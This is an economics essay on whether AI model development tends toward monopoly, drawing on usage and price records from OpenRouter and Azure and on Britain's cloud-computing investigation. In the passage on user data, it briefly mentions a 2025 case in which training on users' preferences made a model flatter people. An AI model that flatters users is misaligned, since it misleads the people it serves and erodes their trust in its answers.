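A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two can. The condition is C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. Economists call such costs subadditive. The developer in the earlier example, with $1 billion of training and $1 a unit of inference, meets the condition at every scale. To supply ten billion units, one such firm would spend $11 billion, while two would spend a combined $12 billion.

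The legal scholar Tejas Narechania applied the idea to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), which Goldstein and Salib quote and dispute. He pointed to the same economies of scale as Vipra and Korinek and concluded that machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive".

AI models meet the definition of a natural monopoly, but that isn't enough to predict that one firm will take the whole market. Any product with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost meets the definition, including the one in the free-entry model, where five firms survive. If training a model costs $1 billion, two firms that each train one spend $1 billion more than a single firm would, but customers don't see the extra spending and have no reason to prefer the arrangement with the lowest total cost. A natural monopoly becomes an actual monopoly only if something lets the leading firm offer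 lower prices or a better product than its rivals.

Korinek and Vipra offer several possible explanations, including economies of scope. A single model can correct prose, check code and plan holidays, so a developer can spread its training cost over many markets. This favours a few general models over many specialised ones, but one company doesn't have to serve every market, because application builders can rent a general model and adapt it themselves.

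Skilled workers are also scarce, so a newcomer often has to hire people from the leading firms and pay them extra to move. That extra pay is a barrier to entry in Stigler's sense. Researchers also prefer employers with a lot of compute, which makes hiring harder for a newcomer with little capital.

Korinek and Vipra add three forces that could make a lead grow. Users tend to stay with the product they already use. Their conversations provide training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. A laboratory with better models can also use them to build the next generation faster.

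In 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market in which one model, GPT-4, was well ahead. Their later paper describes a more competitive one. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had produced something better than the original GPT-4, and users who compared answers side by side preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55.3 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model among the top three within 17 months. Vipra and Korinek took this as a sign of how open the frontier was to anyone willing to pay.

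They still saw a risk that the market would concentrate later, as digital platform markets did in the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others. Eventually most could no longer bear the losses and left, and the remaining one or few began to earn monopoly profits.

Korinek and Vipra thought AI prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of answering queries. Firms that price at marginal cost never recover their fixed costs. They can keep going while investors expect a much larger market, but if the market doesn't grow that much, firms will leave until the survivors can charge more, so a price war is poor evidence that a market will stay competitive.

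### Cheap following

Goldstein and Salib think the leader's advantage wears off too quickly for any of this to happen. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, and say that most of the compute in a frontier model goes toward the last bit of performance. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and less than two years later DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. They write that railways would have made poor monopolies if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. At that rate, a rival could have built the same line four years later for a sixty-fourth of the price.

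The $5 million covers only the final training run. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, but reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research. They add that anyone can now train a model like V3 for about the same sum. But a company can't build much of a business on a two-year-old model that others give away. It has to keep up with newer models, and MiniMax and Z.ai spent more than $100 million a year on research compute to do that.

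The existence of followers also does not show how much they restrain the leaders. Suppose customers compare quality per dollar, as in Sutton's model, and the leader's AI model is worth twice as much to them as the follower's. If each costs $1 per unit to run, the leader can charge just under $2 and still win every sale. The follower limits the leader's price but earns nothing. It does better where customers care less about quality, or where its model is cheaper to run.

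Much of the disagreement is about which market to measure. Goldstein and Salib count all advanced models, including free ones a few months behind the frontier, while their opponents mostly have frontier models in mind. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints in the industry, notes how much judgments about market power depend on how the market is defined. The wider definition seems right for summarising emails, but for research mathematics or long programming jobs, a six-month-old model may be no substitute for the latest one.

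Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed costs are small relative to revenue. They compare about $1 billion for GPT-5's training run and perhaps $5 billion for inference with the more than $13 billion in revenue they expected OpenAI to earn in 2025. This is the right comparison for estimating how many firms the market can support, and the free-entry formula gives three. But the final training run is only a small part of the fixed cost. If the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 is used instead, the formula gives one. The market has since grown a great deal, and Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is enough for three firms with budgets of $5 billion, although budgets have grown too.

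To support its title, however, the essay must show that AI costs are not subadditive, and comparing costs with revenue does not show this. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a ping-pong ball factory that reaches full capacity, so that a second firm can build the next factory as cheaply as the first could. A trained model has no such limit, because a developer that runs out of capacity can add chips and copy the file.

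The argument about product differentiation is stronger. If some people prefer Claude's manner and others think ChatGPT is better at mathematics, no single firm can serve everyone well, whatever its costs. In Polo's survey, too, a market can support more firms when their products are weaker substitutes. The drawback is that each firm then has some power over its own price. In one of the models he covers, firms still charge a markup even with an unlimited number of sellers.

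Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that some market power is beneficial. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, showed that innovation is strongest when firms face enough competition to keep trying but can still profit from success. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to that point, with about four firms at the frontier and followers close behind. If a natural monopoly emerges, they advise governments to do "nothing, at least for now".

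That advice depends on followers catching up neither too slowly nor too quickly. Leaders can overcharge if followers take years, and nobody recovers the cost of a frontier model if they take weeks. The theory implies that there is a best speed, but Goldstein and Salib have no measurement showing that AI is near it. They also describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion of revenue and keep about 1 per cent as profit, charging little more than the cost of running their models. In the Cournot model, each of four firms would have a margin of 25 per cent of its price. A 1 per cent margin could pay for research only if research had fallen to about 1 per cent of revenue, and the market could then support far more than four firms.

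Goldstein and Salib deliberately limit their essay to the market for general-purpose models, leaving out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. They accept that this excludes arguments about vertical integration. In their analysis, follower firms can therefore buy compute on ordinary terms. A follower that rents its chips from a company with a competing model may not get those terms, and its costs would then depend on that company's decisions as well as on progress in algorithms.

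### Whether a lead grows by itself

The argument from user data holds only if extra data keeps improving the model. Suppose every doubling of data adds the same amount of quality, and the leader has 100 units to the follower's 10. The follower then needs 10 more units to gain as much quality as the leader would from 100 more. If users arrive in proportion to the data each firm already has, both improve at the same rate and the quality gap stays constant. If returns fall faster than that, the follower catches up. Joshua Gans's *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), summarised by Korinek and Vipra, finds more generally that learning from users can favour the lagging firm when returns to data diminish quickly enough.

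Gans also distinguishes training data from input data, which is the information a model needs for a particular task. Training data mainly affects whether a firm can enter the market, while input data affects the cost and quality of what firms already sell. A start-up may be able to buy or generate enough training data and still lose a hospital contract to the company that already holds the patient records.

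The OECD's policy brief, which cites the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2025) among others, takes the more worried view. It says that feedback from data, network effects, lock-in and early access to the best models could compound a first mover's advantage. Diminishing returns offer less protection against that combination, since a customer whose files and habits are tied to one supplier may stay even after a rival has caught up in quality.

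Goldstein and Salib believe user data no longer matters much, because models now improve largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and progress depends on how many good practice environments engineers can build. They also cite OpenAI's sycophancy problem in 2025, when training on users' preferences made a model flatter people. Korinek and Vipra had already conceded that user data was not the main source of improvement, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they first appear to.

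Reinforcement learning weakens the data argument but adds to the fixed cost F, because developers must still pay for practice environments before the first sale. Goldstein and Salib also allow that user data could matter again for work that AI cannot practise on a computer. They give the example of a model learning an electrician's job by directing a person over video. A developer with many customers in such a trade would then have data that a newcomer could not easily buy.

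They do not answer the strongest argument for concentration, which is about AI research. If a laboratory's own models help it progress 20 per cent faster than a follower, a lead of six months becomes eighteen months after five years. Korinek and Vipra say this holds only if further progress does not get harder too quickly. The effect is also weaker if followers can use the leader's best models. They therefore suggest that governments might ensure swift outside access to the most capable tools, or require companies to share research results, though they note that sharing brings safety risks.

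This loop differs from the fixed-cost argument because it would work even if training runs were cheap. A well-funded newcomer could pay for the same chips and still fall behind, because the leader would have better researchers, including AI systems. Money still matters because the automated researchers need chips too, and Kaplan has said that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

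### The threat of entry

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in 1982 that even a natural monopolist may have to charge no more than its average cost. Polo explains that if an incumbent charges more, an outsider can buy the same equipment, undercut the incumbent slightly, serve the whole market for a short time and sell the equipment before the incumbent changes its price. The incumbent can prevent this hit-and-run entry only by keeping its price at average cost. Economists call a market that works like this perfectly contestable.

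Under the conditions Polo lists, there are no legal restrictions on entry. Customers and production adjust at once, while prices take time to change. The entrant has the same technology as the incumbent, and customers see the two products as equal and can switch freely. If the entrant leaves, it recovers the full remaining value of its investment.

Sunk costs break the last condition. If an incumbent's chips cost $400 million and last four years, it needs $100 million a year to cover them. An entrant that buys the same chips, stays for one year and resells them at their full remaining value of $300 million also pays $100 million. If it gets back only half of that value, its year costs $250 million, and the incumbent can collect up to $150 million a year above its own costs before entering for a year becomes worthwhile. If the entrant gets nothing back, that margin rises to $300 million.

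Chips have a resale market, so a firm that owns them can recover part of their cost if it leaves. The cost of a training run is harder to recover, whether the chips are owned or rented. AI also reverses the theory's timing condition, that a newcomer can enter before existing firms change their prices. A developer can cut its API price in an afternoon, while a newcomer needs months to train a model, so the price that attracted the newcomer may be gone by the time it enters.

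Application builders come much closer to the ideal. They can rent a model by the token, offer a product and close it down with little to write off. The condition most likely to fail for them is that customers see a newcomer's product as equal to an incumbent's. New US airlines faced a similar problem after deregulation in the late 1970s. Entry looked easy because aircraft could move between routes, but incumbents kept the best take-off and landing slots and reorganised their flights around large hubs. As a result, passengers did not see a newcomer's flight as equal, and the incumbents held on to their hubs.

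### Predictions that records could refute

These models disagree about things that researchers can measure:

| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free entry with a given fixed cost | The number of leading firms grows with the square root of S/F | Sales outgrow research budgets for years and no new firm reaches the front |
| Sutton's endogenous sunk costs | Research budgets grow in step with sales, and a few firms keep most of the market | Research shrinks to a small part of the leaders' revenue, or their shares keep falling |
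| Feedback from user data | The developer with the most users pulls ahead in quality | Developers with far fewer users repeatedly overtake it |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Followers fall further behind as AI does more of the research | The lag stays the same or shrinks |
| Cheap following | Profit on any given capability disappears soon after followers match it | Leaders keep high margins on things that followers also offer |
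| Contestable markets | Even a single seller charges about its average cost | Prices fall only after a rival has actually entered |

In Sutton's model, a firm's fixed cost equals 1/N of its revenue once the market has settled, which is about 31 per cent with γ = 3. Anthropic's research compute was 91 per cent of its revenue in 2025, so it was spending for a larger market than the one it had. Its total compute bill has since fallen sharply relative to revenue. If research compute levels off near a third of revenue, that would support Sutton's model, but if it keeps falling towards a few per cent, that would favour the simple free-entry model.

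Counting developers is a weaker test than it seems. The OECD found 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight over three years. Both increases are consistent with easy entry, and the second counts against the prediction of a quick monopoly. But Sutton's limit applies to how far the largest firms' shares can fall, and it allows for dozens of small firms alongside them. A proper test needs shares of spending, which the OECD describes as difficult to obtain. The lag between leaders and followers is also weak evidence about the research loop, because a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own researchers will seem less far ahead than it is.

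## What usage and price records show about the market for AI models

Model developers seldom reveal how much customers use their models or pay for them. Most public evidence comes from marketplaces, especially OpenRouter, which lets software developers use hundreds of models through one API. OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the model, charges a fee of about 5.5 per cent, and publishes each model's price and token usage.

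Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected these pages and built a complete daily record from January 2025. They used it alongside data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, on individual firms' use of models between July 2023 and June 2025. Three of the four researchers have positions at Amazon or Microsoft, which sell access to models. In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that uses only OpenRouter data and finds the same trends in entry, prices and turnover.

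Neither source represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and programming took nearly half of their tokens in late 2025. Azure's customers are more established, but they had few options besides OpenAI's models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of all inference. OpenRouter processed about 100 trillion tokens in all of 2025, while Chinese models processed about 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to a Chinese official cited by BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. OpenRouter is therefore a poor source for market shares, but it is a good one for list prices because it takes them directly from the sellers.

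### Who has entered

During 2025 the number of models that OpenRouter had ever offered rose from 253 to 651, and the number of organisations behind them rose from 43 to 85. Both are running totals, so neither falls when a developer quits, and some of the 85 only modified other people's models. Nearly all the newcomers made open-weight models. By December there were 75 open-weight developers and only ten closed-weight ones, a number unchanged since April. Those ten include most of the frontier developers, so nearly all the new entrants in these records were behind the frontier.

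The OECD counted 47 developers in cloud providers' catalogues in April 2026, which probably misses some Chinese developers. The same catalogues listed 453 active models, up from 22 in January 2024. Some entrants come from other industries. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors.

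Other newcomers don't train models. Any firm with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell inference on it. The number of companies selling inference through OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Sixteen of them offered DeepSeek-V3 when Nagle and Yue checked, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. These hosts need to buy or rent hardware, but they avoid the research spending that makes it expensive to follow the leading developers. They compete on price and speed because the product is otherwise the same.

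### The price of a given capability

Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on an index that combines eight standard tests, then tracked the cheapest model in each group. The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, halving about every two and a half months. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell much more slowly, by nearly 80 per cent, and took about a year to halve.

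The estimates of a thousandfold and a fivefold fall in price differ partly because their methods differ. Demirer and colleagues take the lowest price in each group, whereas the OECD's *AIKoD data* averages the catalogue prices of all the providers that sell a model. The OECD assumes that three-quarters of a typical user's tokens are input (the text the user sends) and a quarter are output, so a model that charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a blended price of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = $4 per million tokens.

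Users of reasoning models also pay for intermediate text they never see. If a model writes four hidden tokens for every visible one, the output cost is five times as large and the blended price becomes $14. The OECD's note mistakenly defines this correction as visible output divided by total output, which would cut the price to $2. Its calculations presumably use the inverse.

The thousandfold figure also relies on test scores. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on the test questions. A small, cheap model that matches GPT-4 on tests may still be worse at some of the work customers used GPT-4 for.

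Customers who always want a current model have seen almost no fall in price. Developers of closed models usually keep a model's launch price for its whole life and charge about the same for its successor, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Throughout 2025, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The models they used improved, with the index score of the median token rising from 0.30 to 0.44.

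The journal version, quoted at length in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, gives three reasons for the fall in prices. Developers reach the same capability with fewer parameters, so each answer takes less computation. Hardware and serving software have improved, and sellers compete. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and credits competition for the faster fall afterwards, but the statistical test detects only a change in the trend, not its cause. Efficiency and competition are also connected, because dozens of hosts can use a more efficient open-weight model to undercut each other.

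### Why bills rise while token prices fall

The bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. At $5 per million tokens, a chatbot answer that takes 2,000 tokens costs one cent. If the price falls by 80 per cent to $1 per million, the same answer costs a fifth of a cent. But if the customer then asks an agent to fix a fault in a program, and the agent uses a million tokens reading files, running tests and correcting itself, the task costs $1, a hundred times as much as the original answer.

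Discounts lower this cost. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, and providers charge far less for input they have already processed and stored (cached). If nine-tenths of the million tokens were cached and cost a tenth of the normal price, the task would cost 19 cents. The OECD uses catalogue prices, which often leave out such discounts, and OpenRouter did not report cached tokens in the records Demirer and colleagues used, so their averages overstate what developers paid. Large customers also negotiate private terms that appear in neither source.

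Lower prices raise total spending only if use grows by a larger percentage than the price falls. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts selling the same open-weight model and found that a host with a 10 per cent lower price sold about 11 per cent more tokens. Other hosts would otherwise have sold some of those extra tokens, and OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts by default, so total use responds less to price than a single host's sales do. They concluded that a price cut would probably not raise total spending in the short run.

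*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found an even weaker link between price and use. Models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. The cheapest models are often the weakest, so this comparison mixes the effects of price and quality. Neither study captures the new uses firms find for AI over several years, which have probably mattered more than any single price cut.

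Business spending on AI has risen quickly. Firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) tracks AI spending by one payments company's customers. Its index averaged 100 from December to April, then stood at 782 in May, 474 in June and 990 in July.

Application builders have low entry costs, but their running costs can grow much faster than their revenue. A start-up that charges $20 a month and pays 19 cents per agent task loses money on a customer who runs more than 105 tasks a month. It can switch to a cheaper model, limit use or charge by the task, but a larger company can afford to lose money on heavy users for longer. The start-up also cannot count on tokens continuing to get cheaper, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June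 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Leaders change often

The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 per cent of its tokens. The same ten had about 30 per cent in September and none in February, because nobody had released them yet. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among developers at some point that year. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent and Google's at just over 40.

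The models that perform best at each price, which the OECD calls the AI economic frontier, also change quickly. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that better and cheaper models replaced about 30 per cent of them every month.

This turnover is evidence against the theory that the developer with the most users pulls steadily ahead. It is weaker evidence that companies with less capital can compete, because the companies that took turns at the top of OpenRouter in 2025 could all raise billions of dollars. Demirer and colleagues also found that most categories of use were concentrated at any given moment, with an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000, above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. In translation the HHI approached 8,000, about the level of a market in which two firms have 89 and 11 per cent of sales. The market as a whole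 is less concentrated, since different developers lead in different categories. Du estimates that the HHI for inference fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to a change from about two equal-sized firms to about five.

Individual customers seem to switch models less often than the rankings change. The share of Azure customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of those firms sent more than 90 per cent of their tokens to a single model. Nearly all the popular models on Azure were OpenAI's, so even firms that used several often had only one supplier. By contrast, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models. But people choose OpenRouter because they want to switch easily, so the Azure result is probably closer to how large firms behave.

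### Cheap models that buyers passed over

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than closed models with the same index score. But the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30 per cent for much of 2025. It reached 45 per cent in August and fell to 25 per cent by December, after many customers switched to a fast, cheap closed model from xAI for programming.

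Nagle and Yue looked more closely at May to September 2025. Open-weight models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored nearly 90 per cent as high on a test of graduate-level science. They accounted for 21 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of spending. In one September week, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek may not have received all of that money, because other hosts can sell access to its models without paying for the weights.

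To estimate the cost of this preference, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that had an open-weight alternative with both a lower price and a higher test score. Moving all use of those closed models to the alternatives would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent. In a market of $35.1 billion, that would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. This estimate assumes that customers everywhere choose models as OpenRouter's customers do. Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter's customers are probably more open to alternatives than most, which would make the estimate conservative.

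They suggest that buyers stay with closed models because switching takes work, because they trust familiar brands or because they distrust foreign models, but they could not separate these motives. The tests may also overrate open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. They think two newer open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. If open-weight models were less useful in 2025 than the tests indicated, buyers were partly right to pay more for closed models and could not have saved the full $24.8 billion.

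The finding that open-weight models have less than 30 per cent of tokens is out of date. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that in one week in mid-2026 they had 69.1 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models. Fortune reported that at one point in July all five of the most-used models came from Chinese companies. Trust and habits may have changed as well, but a rise this fast suggests that many buyers had avoided open-weight models because they were less capable.

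### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI measures the lag by finding when the best closed model first reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists four recent results:

| Published | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
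| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lags come from specialised tests, so the table does not show that the gap doubled in a year, but the gap has stopped shrinking. On the science test that Nagle and Yue used, open-weight models took an average of 27 weeks to catch up in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. The general lag of four months in 2026 is if anything slightly longer than the 2025 figure. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. None of these comparisons includes models that laboratories have not released.

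Leading models keep their position for only a few months, so a four-month lag is long. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models lost little. By the time a follower matches a leading model, the best-paying customers may therefore have moved to its successor. Followers can still serve less demanding customers, but much of that work pays little. In December 2025, nine-tenths of OpenRouter's tokens went to models with an index score of about 0.6 or less, although the best scored above 0.7. Translation needed far less capability than programming, and customers paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens for it, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation.

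### Shares of tokens and shares of money

OpenRouter warns that token volume is not a measure of requests, users or spending. Models divide text into tokens differently, and some write much longer answers than others. Differences in price matter even more. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) puts the price of premium developers' tokens at 10 to 30 times that of other developers' tokens. If open-weight models have 69 per cent of tokens and all other tokens cost ten times as much, open-weight models' share of spending is 0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 0.31 × 10), or 18 per cent. At thirty times the price, it is 7 per cent. Both results are rough, since some closed models are cheap too.

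China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI (2026) also found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Open-weight models were overtaking closed ones on OpenRouter in the same months, but the two companies still grew faster than in any previous year.

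Shares of business spending are harder to measure. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated how much companies used each developer's models through APIs. The venture capital firm a16z asked large companies how they divided their budgets, and Slash recorded its customers' payments.

| Source | Period | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | API use | 25% | 32% | Google 20%, Meta's Llama 9%, DeepSeek 1% |
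| a16z | Around the start of 2026 | Share of budget | About 56% | Not given | Not given |
| Slash | July 2026 | Payments | 30% | About 68% | Just over 2% |

These sources differ too much to show which company leads. Slash's figure for everyone else is probably too low, because a firm that uses Google's models through its ordinary cloud account may not be counted as a buyer of AI. Still, both sources that give figures for smaller developers show them with a small share. The 2 per cent in Slash's data also includes application builders such as Runway, which makes video tools, and Lovable, which makes software-building tools.

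### Whether entrants with little revenue count as competition

A company that needs translation, document sorting or routine programming can choose among many open-weight models, and a dozen or more hosts offer the popular ones. If one host raises its price, switching to another takes little work because the model is the same. This is a large part of why application builders can start with so little money, and it does not depend on whether the developers that trail the leading labs make a profit.

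The pressure on frontier developers is weaker. In Demirer and colleagues' weekly data, weighted by use, prices of open-weight models changed in 10.5 per cent of observations, compared with 0.9 per cent for closed models. The leaders mostly respond to followers by offering a better model at the old price, much as Sutton's theory of spending on quality would predict. Prices show some signs of pressure too, such as the cuts and discounts that reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million in the third quarter of 2026. But customers in 2025 paid six times as much for closed models, which suggests that followers do not take away the profit on every capability soon after matching it, unless closed models were better in ways that the tests missed.

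Entry counts are poor evidence that newcomers can support themselves by training models, because dozens of developers have entered but most of the money goes to two. BOFIT describes profitability in China's AI industry as weak, because publishing open models relies largely on revenue that has yet to arrive. Investors or parent companies have to cover the shortfall, and they may not do so for long. Open weights have one lasting advantage for buyers, since a developer's models can stay on the market after it fails. Hosts could go on selling them, though the models would put less pressure on the leaders with each new closed release.

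## What official inquiries found about cloud computing and chips

Outside researchers can see list prices and published accounts, but not the contracts between a cloud company and its customers. A competition authority can order companies to hand over contracts, internal data and profit figures, and fine them if they refuse. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used these powers to investigate cloud computing. Its *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* cites written answers from Google and Microsoft, a hearing with Microsoft, and Amazon's data on customers who applied to its scheme for moving elsewhere.

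This evidence has weaknesses too. Authorities usually open an inquiry because they suspect a problem, and many of the complaints come from rivals with something to gain. Authorities publish confidential figures as ranges or leave them out, so outsiders cannot check the calculations. Inquiries are also slow. The timeline in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* begins in October 2022, when the communications regulator Ofcom started a study, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CMA took over the work a year later and published its final decision in July 2025, using market shares from 2024.

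An authority may find that a company's conduct has weakened its rivals, which requires evidence of what the company did and how it affected them. It may also find that a market's structure gives a company the power to harm competition, whether or not the company has used that power. Most findings about cloud computing, and nearly all the concerns about AI, relate to market structure.

### The British cloud investigation

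The CMA looked at two kinds of service. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is raw processing, storage and networking. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds tools for building and running applications, such as managed databases. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on the two in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) gives these shares for the UK and the European Economic Area:

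| Provider | Infrastructure (IaaS), 2024 | Platform (PaaS), 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Even if Microsoft and Amazon each had only 30 per cent of infrastructure sales, together they would contribute 1,800 points to the HHI, and Google's share would raise the index above the American threshold for high concentration. At 40 per cent each, they would contribute 3,200 points.

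The CMA concluded that both companies had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, and it expected their lead to last. It attributed this partly to the large sums a newcomer must sink into data centres, networks and servers, and partly to economies of scale and customers' preference for a supplier with a wide range of services. Such lasting returns fit Bain's definition of an entry barrier and are the best official evidence that capital requirements protect the leaders in cloud computing. However, the summary contains no profit figures, and estimates of returns depend on how accountants value data centres and divide shared costs, for example between Amazon's cloud and retail businesses.

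The CMA calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5 per cent above the level in a well-functioning market. It used the 5 per cent only as an illustration and did not measure an actual overcharge.

Fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider in a year. Some may stay because they are satisfied, but the CMA also found obstacles that would discourage a dissatisfied customer from leaving. The most visible are egress fees, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. If the fee were 5 cents per gigabyte, a medical company that spends $10,000 a month on cloud services and stores 500 terabytes of scans would pay $25,000 to move them elsewhere, while a games company with the same monthly bill and 10 terabytes of data would pay $500.

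Egress fees matter much less for training language models. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would fill roughly 60 terabytes. Moving that data at the same rate would cost $3,000, compared with tens of millions of dollars for chip rental. Companies that build applications using video or scans are more exposed, because they may pay the fee each time a model in another cloud reads the data.

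The cost of technical obstacles to switching is harder to estimate. Cloud companies offer similar services with different features and interfaces, so a program written around one company's database needs changes to run on another's. The CMA also pointed to delays when data moves between clouds and to staff who know only one system. Many customers thought switching was not worth the cost.

The CMA did not accept every complaint. Some companies had objected to cloud credits, the free usage that large providers offer to win customers and that smaller providers cannot match. The CMA found that credits were not harming competition at the time but could if they grew. It also found that rivals could compete profitably against agreements that commit customers to a certain amount of spending.

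The CMA's clearest finding of exclusion concerned Microsoft's software. A company that relies on Windows Server or the database program SQL Server can run it on Azure or on a rival's cloud, but the rival has to buy the rights from Microsoft. For some products, Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more than it charged some of its own cloud customers. If Amazon paid $50 for a licence that an Azure customer could get for $45, Amazon would have to lose money on the software or charge more than Azure for it, however cheap its servers were. Microsoft also withheld some products from both rivals. The CMA thought Amazon's and Google's estimated profit margins were consistent with partial foreclosure, meaning that Microsoft's terms weakened the two companies without driving them out.

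The rivals that Microsoft weakened are among the richest companies in the world. The case is good evidence that a vertically integrated supplier can use one product to handicap competitors in the market for another, but it does not involve start-ups or AI models.

The CMA found that AI had done little to change competition between cloud providers. Only a small number of customers, mostly model developers, rented specialised AI chips, and those chips were not a substitute for ordinary cloud services. Few customers chose a provider because of its AI. The CMA expected AI to matter more later but could not tell which provider would gain.

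Microsoft and Amazon rejected the CMA's findings, City AM reported in *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance*. Amazon argued that the CMA had disregarded evidence of strong competition, and Microsoft argued that investment and AI had made the market more dynamic than ever.

### Voluntary changes in Britain

The final decision ordered neither company to do anything. It recommended that the CMA's board consider giving both of them strategic market status, a legal designation that allows the authority to set binding rules for a company. In March 2026 the board took a softer route and accepted voluntary changes. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the companies promised their UK customers:

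| Change | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Time to leave without paying egress fees | 180 days, up from 60 | 180 days, up from 90 |
| Moving data between clouds that a customer uses side by side | At cost, including on Microsoft's premium network | At cost |
| Direct links to rivals' data centres | Amazon by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 | Google first, Microsoft by summer 2026, with a free tier |

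The changes are voluntary, but both companies agreed to write the egress terms into customers' contracts, so customers can enforce them. Customers can also now leave a single service without paying egress fees and keep the rest. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) presents the changes as a response to issues the CMA had raised, but the CMA saw no material progress on software licensing, the most serious of those issues.

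Smaller companies were divided. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* quotes Mark Boost, head of the British cloud provider Civo, who said voluntary arrangements would have no real impact. Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, urged the CMA to act quickly if Microsoft and Amazon broke their promises.

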